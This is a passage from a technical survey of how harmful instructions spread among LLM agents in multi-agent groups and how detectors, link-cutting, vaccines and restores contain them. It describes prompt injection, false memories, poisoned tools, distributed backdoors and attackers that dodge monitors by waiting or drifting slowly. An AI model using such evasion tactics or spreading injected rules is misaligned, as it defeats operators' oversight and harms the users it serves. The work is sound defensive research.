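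They also tried to predict the results from the attacker's eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for an agent whose neighbours are well connected. Centrality correlated negatively with accuracy, as one would expect if a central attacker does more damage, though they count the prediction as a failure because the correlation was negative. It was as strong as $-0.9$ on two of the three tests, but there was almost no correlation on the maths problems. Moving the attacker from the star's centre to its edge raised final accuracy on commonsense questions only from 53.5% to 55.5%, so the attacker's own position may matter less than the layout around it.

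The type of content mattered more than the layout. Prejudiced claims hardly spread in any layout. When five agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo produced harmful text, the sixth had a toxicity score of 0.10, while the attackers averaged 0.92. As with mind viruses, content the model had been trained to refuse spread poorly.

### Where the models mislead

Changing the language model can matter more than rewiring the network. When Yu and colleagues repeated the factual test with Claude 3 Haiku, final accuracy was 29% in the chain and 9% in the star, so the safest layout on Haiku did far worse than the riskiest on GPT-4o-mini. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports that the ranking of layouts also depends on the model. In its tests of harmful tasks, the star was riskiest for Qwen3-VL and the fully connected mesh was riskiest for Llama 70B, while GPT-5.4 complied at most 3%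 of the time in any layout. Those tests measured compliance, not spread, but they are a good reason not to choose a layout by its eigenvalue alone.

The models also assume that the infection stays the same, but agents reword what they pass on. AgentWorm's direct messages faded after about three hops on average, in chains where each agent could pass the message to only one other. If an agent contacted five others per cycle, at the measured 74% chance per hop, it would infect 3.7 of them on average unless the wording decayed much further. Some mind viruses became more infectious as they changed.

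A single "contact" in AgentWorm's projection can also take up to 24 conversational turns, because the success rates allow up to three attempts of eight turns each. Five contacts could therefore take 120 turns. The paper doesn't give the length of a cycle. Cleaning 81% per cycle is a realistic target if agents on a busy channel need a week for that many turns, but probably not if they need only an hour.

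The equations leave out chance, which matters in small outbreaks. With a reproduction number of 2.4, an infection that starts in one agent has roughly a 42% chance of dying out before it takes off, because operators happen to clean the first few infected agents early. The long-run levels are also approximate. If the Minimax case runs in steps, with each infected agent making its attempts at random and the operators then cleaning half, about 92% of agents are infected just before each cleaning and 46% just after. The long-run level of 58% lies between the two. The 81% threshold is the same with or without steps.

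The recovery rates are the weakest part of the projection, because nobody measured them. Zhang and colleagues chose 5% to represent occasional oversight and 50% as an extreme case. Under both rates, every infected agent is equally likely to be found, but carriers, which pass the text on without running the task, are harder to spot. The projection also omits carriers. If it included every Kimi agent that passed the text on, operators would have to clean 73% of infected agents each cycle to stop the growth, up from 67%. If operators clean only agents that run the task, each overlooked Kimi carrier could create about 0.75 more carriers per cycle (five contacts at 15%), and the infection would keep growing among agents that look healthy.

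Cleaning in these models also starts at once, but real removal is delayed. If nobody notices the infection for three cycles, one infected Minimax agent becomes about 140, and the administrator then has to clean 81% of the infected agents each cycle just to stop the number from rising.

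## Finding the agent to remove

Operators have to identify infected agents before they can clean them. The epidemic models leave out this step and assume that operators clean only infected agents. Slow detection gives the infection more cycles to grow, and inaccurate detection leaves infected agents running or leads the firm to suspend healthy agents it needs.

### What a detector can observe

The office administrator can search the agents' messages for the rule about customer files. When the rule's wording varies, it helps to also check which agents messaged which others and which agents changed their behaviour afterwards. If the agents work towards a shared answer, such as which supplier to choose, a detector can measure how much each agent moved the group towards it.

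Another source of evidence is a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes and generates text. These may reveal a problem in a message that looks harmless, but only whoever runs the model can read them.

Tool calls can also help identify a malicious agent, because it usually needs a tool to do damage outside the conversation. *AgentShield* (2026) adds decoy tools that an honest agent has no reason to use, so any call to one raises an alarm. It reports 1,728 attempts, across four models, by attackers who knew something about the traps. On the commercial models, only 43 attacks succeeded, and the decoys caught all of them. With a sample that small, the true evasion rate on those models could still be as high as 7%.

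### SentinelNet: scoring each answer

*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives each agent a way to evaluate the others and ignore the worst. The agents debate a question over several rounds, reading each other's answers before they vote.

The judging is done by a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, that turns an answer into a score $R$. Feng and Pan trained it on pairs of answers to the same question, one good and one wrong or misleading. Training mainly reduces the quantity

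$$-\log \sigma\big(R(\text{good}) - R(\text{bad})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the good answer scores well above the bad one. A further term ties the scores to a reference answer.

In each round of a debate, an agent's scorer takes the question, a summary of the discussion so far and every agent's latest reply. It ranks the replies and adds the $k$ lowest-scoring agents to a blacklist, where they stay. The agent then writes its own reply using only the replies from agents not on its blacklist. Each agent keeps its own blacklist, so an agent ignored by one can still influence another.

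The tests used groups of eight agents, three of them malicious. The honest agents ran on Qwen2.5-72B and the malicious ones on the larger Qwen3-235B. The tests covered six attacks, including persuasion, prompt injection and tampering with messages in transit, and used six sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and medicine.

According to the abstract, detection is "close to 100%" within two rounds, but the detailed results are lower. The system classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly, depending on the questions. It missed 9% to 14% of malicious agents and wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest ones.

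The claim that the system recovers 95% of the group's accuracy roughly holds only for the three attacks that Feng and Pan used in training. Under those attacks, accuracy recovered to between 90% and 94%, compared with 97% or 98% without an attack. Under the three attacks left out of training, it recovered to only 83% to 88%. Feng and Pan call these attacks stronger, but at least one of them did less damage at first. Accuracy started at 74% under that attack, compared with 70% under the persuasion attack used in training. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the scorer wasn't trained on these attacks.

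A more basic problem is that some agents always rank last. If $k$ is 3 and all eight agents are honest, each agent still blacklists three others in the first round and may blacklist more later. Every test group contained three malicious agents, so the experiments don't show how much this would harm a group with none.

The scorer also learned to recognise poor answers, not malice, so an honest agent that is bad at arithmetic could end up on the blacklist, but a calendar agent that schedules every meeting correctly and adds the harmful rule at the end might score well.

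### Node evaluation: working back from the decision

*Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the group's final answer to identify which agents contributed to it. It represents the discussion as a graph with one node for each agent in each round and links from senders in one round to receivers in the next.

A separate language model labels each link. The label $g_{ij}$ is 1 if the receiver's next output agrees with the message, −1 if it disagrees and 0 if it does neither. In the last round, an agent scores 1 if its answer matches the group's decision and −1 if it doesn't. The method then works backwards through the rounds with

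$$\text{Score}(i) = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_j g_{ij}\,\text{Score}(j),$$

where $k_i$ is the number of agents that received $i$'s message. A node scores well if it persuaded nodes that themselves scored well. Finally, the method averages each agent's scores over all rounds and flags any agent whose average differs from the others' by at least 1.5, taking the mean of the differences.

A small example shows when this works. Suppose five agents exchange answers once and then vote. One is malicious and gives the same wrong answer both times, while the other four start with the right answer and some of them change their minds. The formula gives these results:

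| Honest agents persuaded | Group's answer | Malicious agent's difference | Largest difference of an honest agent | Malicious agent flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 2.00 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 1 | Right | 1.75 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 | Wrong | 1.50 | 1.00 | Yes, just |
| 3 | Wrong | 1.25 | 1.25 | No |
| 4 | Wrong | 1.00 | 0.25 | No |

The malicious agent stands out most when it has persuaded no other agent. When it has persuaded three of the other four, the one honest agent it has not persuaded looks exactly as unusual as the attacker. A lower threshold for flagging agents would catch the attacker in that case, but it would also flag the honest agent.

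Wu and colleagues expected a successful attacker to stand out by its extremely high score. In this example, the attacker stands out less as the other agents come to agree with it, and more rounds of agreement would narrow the gap between their scores.

Their measured detection rates are much better than the bottom rows suggest, averaging 91% to 96% depending on the layout, the model and the questions. They tested flat groups of five equal agents and layered groups of seven, on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with one agent under attack.

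These attacks often failed to change the group's answer, which may be part of the explanation. On GPT-4o, the flat group's accuracy fell from 89% to 76%, so it still answered most questions correctly, and the method should work best in those cases.

The five attacks included arguing for a wrong answer, deliberately misreading the question, and copying another agent's reply with small changes of meaning. Detection rates for the first, the paper's default attack, were 87% and 89%, although the paper says detection stayed above 90% throughout. It gives no false-alarm rate. The threshold of 1.5 performed best in the experiment, so a new group might need a different one.

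### AcMAS: reading activations

Some attacks leave little in the text for a scorer to find. One example in *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a false record in an agent's memory that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England, when he was actually born in Bloemfontein, South Africa. An agent that repeats the false claim sounds helpful and well informed.

Their system, AcMAS, looks for such attacks in the model's activations. It first collects replies from agents known to be healthy. For each reply, it takes the list of numbers in the model's last layer at the final token, scales the list to a standard length and averages the results into a reference, $\mu$. When an agent later produces a reply with activations $h$, the system computes

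$$\delta = 1 - \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}\cdot \mu .$$

The more the direction of $h$ differs from the reference, the larger $\delta$ becomes. The system flags the agent if $\delta$ exceeds 0.12. This check doesn't require a record of which agents sent messages to which, so it also works when agents act at irregular times. It takes a few milliseconds.

Xu and colleagues tested three types of attack: misleading text disguised as an ordinary query, altered tool results and false memories. They used four open-weight models in groups of 8 to 80 agents, with up to 40% of the agents compromised. In the main tests, on GPT-OSS-20B, the system caught 92% to 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of healthy ones.

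What the system detected is less clear. In the paper's false-memory example, the attacking agents had different standing instructions from the healthy ones, including an order to convince the other agents. Different instructions change a model's activations even when they are harmless, so they may account for part of the measured difference.

Detection was also unreliable on unfamiliar work. When Xu and colleagues built the reference from agents answering commonsense questions and applied it to agents using tools, it flagged every healthy agent. Mixing in 200 healthy examples of the new work cut the false-alarm rate to 16%, and mixing in 300 cut it to 7%. The researchers suggest that rebuilding the reference from 50 to 100 new examples would be quicker.

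The administrator could do that whenever an agent's job changed, but would have to be sure the agent was uninfected when it produced the examples. Otherwise, the examples would help define infected behavior as normal.

The other limit is that the check requires access to the model's activations. A firm that uses Claude or GPT through a paid service receives only text, and the same is usually true of an open model rented from a hosting company. To check the six office agents, the firm would have to run them on its own computers or have the model's supplier do the checking.

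### How far the three results can be compared

| | SentinelNet | Node evaluation | AcMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | Text of each answer | Agreement between agents and the group's decision | Activations |
| Agents in a group | 8 | 5 or 7 | 8 to 80 |
| Malicious or compromised | 3 | 1 | Up to 40% |
| Models | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | Four open models |
| Harmful agents caught | 86–91% | 91–96% on average | 92–95% |
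| Healthy agents flagged | 8–13% | Not reported | 4–7% |

This table is not a reliable ranking of the methods because each team chose its own attacks and questions. Even the results for G-Safeguard, an earlier detector that all three teams used for comparison, differed between papers. Its accuracy was 68% to 73% in Feng and Pan's tests, and its average detection rate was 83% to 91% in Wu and colleagues' tests.

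Most of these tests also checked whether an agent was pushing its group towards a wrong answer. None of the three teams tested an asymptomatic carrier, an agent that does its own work properly but passes on a harmful instruction.

### Attackers that stay quiet

A malicious agent can do harm without saying anything false. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, built one that raised needless concerns and kept asking for more checks. In a group of equals answering general-knowledge questions, it lowered accuracy only from 85% to 83% but increased the amount of text the group paid for by about two-thirds.

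The detector estimates each agent's personality from its early messages, watches for changes and then questions the agents. It caught only 56% of the delaying agents in such groups. It caught 74% to 78% of agents that kept recommending second-best answers, depending on the layout, and up to 95% of openly false or hostile agents.

A malicious agent can also avoid detection by waiting to act. Suppose it gives the right answer for nine rounds and a wrong one in the tenth, when the group votes, and no other agent follows it. Under node evaluation, its average score is 0.8 and everyone else's is 1. The difference of 0.2 is far from the threshold because the nine good rounds outweigh the bad one in the average.

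SentinelNet scores each round separately and could catch the tenth answer, but only after the agent had given it. When agents work in rounds, AcMAS updates its reference after each round using the agents it classifies as healthy, so an attacker that changes slowly enough might gradually shift the reference. Feng and Pan argue that their system would catch gradual manipulation, but they didn't test this. Xu and colleagues leave the problem open.

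### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a platform has 10,000 agents, 10 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious agents and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones, which is better than any result in the table above. It will flag about 10 malicious agents, but also about 100 of the 9,990 healthy ones, so only about one flag in eleven will be correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of agents is malicious, the share of flags that are correct is

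$$\frac{\pi\, d}{\pi\, d + (1-\pi)\, f},$$

where $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. With 10 malicious agents in 10,000, even half of the flags would be correct only if $f$ were about 0.1%. At AcMAS's typical rate of 5%, the platform would flag 500 healthy agents, and at SentinelNet's it would flag between 800 and 1,300.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) notes that Axelsson described this effect for computer intrusion detection in 2000. Studies of agents still tend to obscure it. In the eleven evaluations the paper audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the studies checked what would happen if attacks were rarer.

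They then ran their own test with detectors that read records of tool calls. One simple detector had an 88% chance of ranking a hijacked session above a healthy one. But in 1,000 sessions of which 20 were hijacked, it would raise about 203 alarms, 188 of them false. The false alarm rate depended heavily on which healthy sessions the test included. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary ones but 39% of those that the benchmark included as hard cases.

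Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on one benchmark. All five scored well on it but did no better than chance on another. When the best detector was retrained on the second benchmark, it got nearly everything right, apparently by learning that benchmark's stock phrases. Five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks there and in no healthy session.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, transferred much better. It uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request, and it was not trained on either benchmark. But when it runs on an open Llama model, at most one alarm in ten would be correct if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

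False alarms also build up over time, and a permanent blacklist makes each error last. If a detector checks a healthy agent once a day, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it has a 26% chance of flagging that agent at least once in 30 days.

If the platform gave its 110 flagged agents a second test with the same error rates, about 10 malicious agents and one healthy agent would still be flagged. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, so a message scorer followed by a decoy tool is probably a better combination than two message scorers. Until the second result arrives, a short suspension is easier to justify than de-registration, which may be hard to undo if the agent turns out to be healthy.

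As an infection spreads, a larger share of the flagged agents are infected. With 2,000 infected agents out of 10,000, the same detector would flag 1,980 of them and only 80 healthy ones. Alarms are therefore least reliable at the beginning, when removing a few agents could still stop the outbreak. This is less of a problem for the office than for the platform, because one administrator can inspect all six of the office's agents by hand.

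### Tracing the first source

Suppose a detector correctly flags the mail, calendar and invoice agents on Monday. All three hold the malicious rule and are sending it. The administrator now knows which agents to clean but not where the rule came from. If the source stays open, it can infect the same agents again on Tuesday.

The detectors described above do little to show which agent was compromised first. AcMAS checks each agent's present state, and Xu and colleagues observed that the activations of compromised agents resemble one another. That similarity helps identify infected agents but makes it harder to tell which one was the first. Wu and colleagues found that in the roughly 7% of cases where node evaluation did not fully succeed, it flagged the agents most affected by the attack. Cutting those agents off still helped the group, but an administrator who mistook them for the source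 would investigate the victims.

To find the source, the administrator needs a record of the agents' messages and file changes. Suppose the logs show that the calendar agent changed its persistent file at 10:05, three minutes after a message from the mail agent. The invoice agent changed its file at 11:30, after receiving messages from both. The mail agent received nothing relevant from another agent, but it opened an email from a stranger at 8:50. The mail agent was therefore the first of the three, and the email is the likely origin. If the email contains the rule, the mail agent was compromised and the firm can repair it. Otherwise, the administrator has reason to suspect the supplier.

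The order of the alarms is a poor substitute for these logs. The calendar agent may set off the first alarm just because it handles the most files, while the mail agent passes the rule on without touching any. Timestamps can also mislead, because a stored note or false memory may take days or weeks to have an effect. Text matching often fails after a few hops because agents reword what they pass on, as the go-between on Microsoft's platform did.

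The source of the rule may also be something other than an agent, such as a web page or a skill. The first infected agent is then only the first one that read the rule, and others may read it and become infected after the administrator removes that agent.

Sometimes an attack has no single source. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which several poisoned tools each hide one encrypted fragment of a harmful program. The fragments reach different agents, and something outside the group assembles them after the run. No agent holds the whole program, so checking each agent separately may find nothing.

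Their detector reads everything the group has done so far. It flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, typically with twelve steps still to go, and raised false alarms on about 1% of runs without any fragments. It was slower without the most obvious clues and much less reliable with a different set of tools. A correct alarm applies to the whole run, so the administrator would still have to find the poisoned tools. Removing the agents that used them would leave those tools in place for the next group.

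## Cutting off, replacing or cleaning agents in a working group

An office can't always stop work while the administrator traces the source of an attack. Once a detector flags the mail agent, a defence can act between rounds of messages by cutting the agent's links, replacing the agent or cleaning up what it writes. Researchers have tested all three on groups of agents that answer questions together. They have also tried preparing agents in advance to resist bad messages themselves.

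### G-Safeguard: cutting the outgoing links

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known system of this kind. After each round of discussion, it looks for suspected malicious agents and changes the links between agents before the next round.

It first builds a graph of what the agents have said. Each agent is a node, and each link over which one agent has messaged another is an edge. A small text model turns each agent's replies so far into a list of numbers, and does the same for the messages sent over each link. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

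A neural network then updates each agent's numbers several times, using the agents that sent it messages:

$$h_i^{(l)} = \text{COMB}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \text{AGGR}_{j \to i}\ \psi\big(h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the list for agent $i$ after $l$ updates, and $e_{ij}$ is the list for the messages between agent $i$ and a sender $j$. $\psi$ combines a sender's list with the list for its messages, AGGR pools the results over all senders, and COMB merges the pooled result with the agent's own list. A classifier turns the final list into a probability that the agent is under attack, so an agent's score depends on both what it wrote and which agents sent it messages. Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents in which they knew who the attackers were.

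Finally, the system deletes all outgoing links from the agents it flags. Those agents keep running, keep receiving messages and keep their tools. In the office, the mail agent could no longer send the rule to the calendar agent, but it could still send customer files to the outside address.

The tests covered five models and three kinds of attack. The prompt injection attack gave some agents instructions to argue for wrong answers. The tool attack hid commands in the text that tools return, and the memory attack planted false records. The table shows the share of agents whose answers were wrong or harmful after three rounds, without and with the defence, averaged over the models.

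| Layout | Injection, commonsense questions | Injection, general knowledge | Injection, maths | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 48% → 29% | 37% → 16% | 11% → 8% | 37% → 28% | 31% → 18% |
| Tree | 48% → 31% | 33% → 16% | 10% → 7% | 41% → 29% | 31% → 15% |
| Star | 55% → 30% | 36% → 15% | 10% → 7% | 40% → 21% | 35% → 18% |
| Random | 54% → 29% | 43% → 15% | 10% → 7% | 32% → 22% | 30% → 16% |

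On commonsense questions, the defence helped more in the star and random layouts, where the attack had spread further without it. On maths questions, the attack hardly spread, so the defence had little to prevent.

Cutting links mostly kept the share of agents that gave wrong answers or obeyed the attacker near its starting level, but did not lower it. On the commonsense questions, about 26% of agents were wrong before exchanging any messages. After three rounds, this rose to 51% without the defence and 30% with it. The pattern is clearer in the tool attack on Llama 3.1 agents connected in a star, where 49% had already obeyed the hidden commands at the start and the figure was still 49% after three rounds with the defence.

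The defence sometimes made results worse. Under the tool attack, it raised the share of harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku agents in all four layouts, for example from 17% to 25% in the star. DeepSeek-V3 agents also did slightly worse with it in the tree. The defence's network was trained on GPT-4o-mini conversations, so it may have misjudged other models and cut off healthy agents whose objections would have helped.

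The system was trained on groups of eight agents but also worked well in larger ones. It lowered the share of wrong or harmful answers from 51% to 12% among 65 agents, and from 23% to 2% among 80. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that by the time the system identifies an attacker, the attacker has already corrupted some of the other agents.

### Why a group can fail after the attacker is gone

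Suppose the system cuts the mail agent's links at noon on Monday, after the calendar and invoice agents have adopted the rule. Those two are still connected, so the other three agents, which trust them, now receive the rule from both without any further action by the mail agent. If the six agents made decisions by vote, the two infected agents would also keep their votes.

Zhou and colleagues measured this effect in the three-way comparison described at the start, where leaving infected agents untreated raised attack success. Attack success also rose between the first and third rounds, by 7% for memory attacks and 5% for tool attacks. A group is therefore easier to save in the first round than in the third, because fewer agents need treatment.

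INFA-Guard estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. Because an attacker's replies are bad from the start, while an infected agent's replies change partway through, the detector uses the latest reply, the change since the previous one, and the average over all rounds.

It also uses the fact that an infected agent must have caught the infection from somebody. During training, the detector pays a penalty for each agent $i$ of

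$$P_i^{\text{inf}}\,\Big(1 - \max_{j} P_j^{\text{atk}}\Big)^2 \Big(1 - \max_{j} P_j^{\text{inf}}\Big)^2,$$

where $j$ runs over the agent's neighbours. The penalty is large when the detector is confident that an agent is infected but suspects none of its neighbours. When this happens in use, the system either clears the agent or starts to suspect a neighbour. This reasoning holds only for links the detector can see. If the purchasing agent picked up the rule from a note in the common folder, it might have no suspicious neighbour, and the system could wrongly clear it.

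### Replacing attackers and cleaning the infected

INFA-Guard replaces an attack agent with a copy of the healthy agent that looks least like an attacker. The copy includes that agent's model, role, memory and tools. This works in a discussion group, where every agent answers the same question and any of them can replace another. It would not work in the office, because a copy of the records agent isn't set up to handle the mail, so the firm would need a clean copy of the mail agent.

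If an agent is infected, INFA-Guard cleans only its replies. Zhou and colleagues expect healthy messages from the other agents to return it to normal behavior in later rounds. But if the calendar agent has saved the rule to its persistent file, the system will have to keep cleaning its messages until the file is changed.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, INFA-Guard reduced attack success by an average of 33 percentage points across two models and did better than G-Safeguard on most tasks. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested both systems alongside its own, with results less favourable to INFA-Guard. The table compares Zhou and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini results for a random network layout with Yan and colleagues' results for a tree layout. All figures are shares of agents that gave wrong or harmful answers.

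| Attack | Random: no defence | Random: G-Safeguard | Random: INFA-Guard | Tree: no defence | Tree: G-Safeguard | Tree: INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, commonsense | 59% | 32% | 23% | 50% | 27% | 25% |
| Injection, general knowledge | 41% | 18% | 15% | 42% | 18% | 18% |
| Injection, maths | 18% | 7% | 7% | 23% | 19% | 27% |
| Tool attack | 68% | 13% | 2% | 48% | 21% | 20% |
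| Memory attack | 38% | 18% | 6% | 35% | 14% | 7% |

In the tree, INFA-Guard was clearly ahead only on the memory attack, and on maths it did worse than no defence. The maths questions came from different sets, and neither comparison is neutral because each team was presenting its own system. The three-way experiment is stronger evidence for treating infected agents than INFA-Guard's lead over its rivals.

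The repair step seems to matter in INFA-Guard. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, attack success rose to 12.9%, more than when they removed any part of the detector. The full system increased the models' input text by only 7% and their output text by 9%. In a group of 50 agents, it lowered attack success after three rounds from 17% to 9%.

Yan and colleagues object to cutting links because it also blocks useful messages. Their system looks for the earliest harmful step and repairs it, for instance by deleting a false memory or running a tool again. It then replays the later steps in order so that downstream agents produce new answers. In the tree, this left between 6% and 18% of agents with wrong or harmful answers, depending on the attack. Replaying a discussion is easy, but replaying an office agent's steps can't recall an email it has already sent.

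### Vaccines and safety instructions

The defences described so far react to an attack. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) instead prepared the agents beforehand and measured how much this reduced cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager and an engineer that controlled the laboratory robot. Shortly after work began, one of the other five received a malicious message instructing it to cause a reaction that would blow up the laboratory. The attack succeeded if an agent ordered the robot to carry out the reaction, which usually required the message to pass through several agents.

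Two of the four defences were written instructions. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to work against the spread. The other two were "vaccines", false memories placed at the start of an agent's history. In the passive vaccine, the agent remembered refusing a malicious request. In the active one, it also remembered warning its colleagues. None of the four defences mentioned explosions. One vaccine, for example, was about a request to post the laboratory's microscope to a stranger.

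The team ran 36 simulations for each defence on each of five OpenAI models from 2024. In a separate test, the team counted how many unusual but harmless requests the agents accepted.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
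| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

All four defences reduced the number of messages from compromised agents, by up to 2.8 for GPT-4 Turbo with the passive instruction. In one run with the active vaccine, the first agent fell for the attack and passed it on, but the agents it wrote to became suspicious and warned the others.

The active vaccine allowed 18 explosions in 180 simulations, against 22 with the active instruction, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The difference in cooperation was much larger. Agents with written instructions refused a large share of harmless requests, while vaccinated agents accepted about as many as before. Perhaps a remembered example gives the agent a clearer idea of what an attack looks like, whereas a general order to be careful applies to anything odd, but the experiment did not test this.

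The effects varied widely between models. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both vaccine instructions prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless requests accepted fell from 92% to 26% with the passive instruction and 17% with the active one. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, explosions rose from 14% of simulations to 28% and 33%, respectively. With GPT-4o-mini, the laboratory exploded in half the simulations, with or without the passive instruction.

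Accepting odd requests is also a rough measure of cooperation. Peigné and colleagues didn't measure whether the vaccinated agents did better chemistry. They used 12 malicious messages in one imagined workplace and didn't tune them to get past the vaccines.

### Why one warning worked and another did not

Written warnings worked much better in one of the studies described earlier than in another. A short paragraph stopped all four of the action messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, but 37% of attacks still succeeded under the strictest written rule that Zhang and colleagues tested against AgentWorm. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

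The attack route explains part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that, with the strictest rule in place, attacks succeeded in 50% of trials through skills, 35% through direct messages and 25% through web pages. The mind viruses arrived as direct messages, so 35% is the fairer comparison. That figure is based on only 20 trials, 7 of which succeeded, but it is still far from zero.

The storage location of the harmful text is a less convincing explanation. In both studies the text usually ended up in a file that the agent loads as instructions. AgentWorm's text could then override a rule in the same file, which can explain why an infected agent went on to obey the text. It can't explain why the agent saved the text, because the agent must already have broken the rule to do so. Zhang and colleagues did not try keeping the rule somewhere with more authority.

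The warnings also differed in content, with the AgentWorm rule protecting configuration files and the mind virus warning targeting requests to pass something on. Neither team tried the other's warning. The attacks differed too, as AgentWorm's text looked like routine setup steps, while mind viruses often appealed to continuity or tradition.

AgentWorm could also try up to three times. If the attempts were independent, a 37% success rate over three would correspond to

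$$1 - (1 - 0.37)^{1/3} \approx 14\%$$

per attempt. That is closer to the 5% that the best tuned mind virus achieved against a warned agent, though nobody measured single attempts under the rule.

Finally, the two teams used different models. The attempts to defeat the mind virus warning ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, while the AgentWorm rules ran on four models from other companies. This difference could matter, because in the laboratory results the same instruction made GPT-4o safe and GPT-3.5 Turbo more dangerous.

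Only the route explanation has direct experimental support, and it isn't sufficient by itself. Testing the mind virus warning against AgentWorm on the same models would answer much of the question. Until then, the administrator can add such a warning with little effort, but should still use the sandbox or another control that keeps agents from rewriting their own instructions.

### What a clean copy does not restore

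If prevention fails, the obvious repair is to restore the agent from a copy saved before the infection. There is little evidence on how well this works. Only 27 of the 435 works covered by the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) address recovery, and none of them reports how often it succeeds, how much is lost or what resources it requires.

A copy used to restore an agent has to include everything that can carry the harmful text. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), deleting the bad turns from a conversation doesn't undo file changes or requests the agent has already sent. The operator also has to clear those turns from the saved session history, reverse any memory entries that came from them, and remove leftover data on the server that runs the model. *SafeHarness* (2026) proposes saving the agent's memory together with its files, so that a false memory can't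 survive when the agent is restored to an earlier state.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause new harm. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then asks Bob's service to confirm the receipt. The service returns a faulty response that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent pays again. Because the model generates a new reference number, the bank treats this as a second payment. Similarly, an invoice agent restored from Sunday's copy might pay Monday's bills twice.

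*Safe to Resume?* (2026) finds more generally that an agent restored exactly to its saved state can still be insecure, because the world has changed since the save. For example, if the owner withdrew one of the agent's permissions at noon, restoring a copy from that morning might bring the permission back.

Repairing one agent is also not enough if others hold something derived from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that operators should measure recovery across all the affected items they have found, not just the first one reported. For the office, that means measuring recovery in the shared folder and the calendar and invoice agents as well as the mail agent.

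### A sequence for the six-agent office

By Monday afternoon, the administrator knows from the logs that the mail, calendar and invoice agents hold the rule. The purchasing agent has not yet read the note in the common folder. A reasonable order of work would be:

1. **Cut links on the first credible alarm.** The alarm may be false, and links are easy to restore. The administrator should block the suspect's outside connections as well as its messages to colleagues. Cutting links is enough only while the evidence is weak and the agent's remaining tools can do little damage.

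2. **Suspend when the rule turns up in an agent's files, or at once if the agent can send out data or money.** All three infected agents should stop together, including their scheduled jobs. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that a mind virus can recolonise a network unless the operator resets most of the infected agents at once. The support, records and purchasing agents can go on working if the administrator locks the common folder.

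3. **Save the evidence, then close the routes.** The administrator copies the files and logs of the suspended agents before changing anything, since a clean restore would erase the record of who infected whom. The next job is to remove the note and block the email that started the attack.

4. **Restore from a copy older than the first contact.** The mail agent opened the email at 8:50, so Sunday night's copy is a sensible choice for all three. Before restarting the invoice agent, somebody has to compare its list of unpaid bills with the bank's records. If the only copy of an agent already contains the rule, the firm should rebuild the agent from its original settings.

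5. **Reconnect gradually.** Each agent returns with the sandbox on and a tested warning or vaccine in place. *SafeHarness* suggests restoring privileges one level at a time after a run of safe actions, for example five. That is a short trial for an attacker willing to wait, so access to customer files should come back last.

6. **Remove an agent that has no trustworthy state to return to.** If the email turns out to be harmless and the rule came with the mail agent from its supplier, a clean copy will contain the same fault. The same decision makes sense if an agent starts spreading the rule again after a restore, with every known route closed. The firm then needs a mail agent from another supplier, and it has to revoke the old one's credential and take it off the registry.

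## How an agent is de-registered, step by step

Once the office decides to drop its mail agent for good, the administrator has to revoke the agent's credential and remove the agent from the registry. The effect of these two steps depends on how the registry works. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public directory of agents modelled on the Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses. The design covers every stage from an agent's application to its removal.

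### From application to directory entry

An ANS agent has a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a public key, with which others check the signatures. Its certificate is a signed statement that the public key belongs to that agent. To get one, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It sends a registration authority its name, abilities and technical details, along with a request for a certificate.
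2. The registration authority checks the applicant's identity and details against the registry's rules, either automatically or by human review, and rejects the application if they fail.
3. If they pass, it asks a certificate authority to issue the certificate.
4. The registry stores the certificate with the agent's details.

When the calendar agent later looks up the mail agent by name, the service finds the entry, verifies its signature and certificate, and returns the address. The two agents then communicate directly, without going through ANS.

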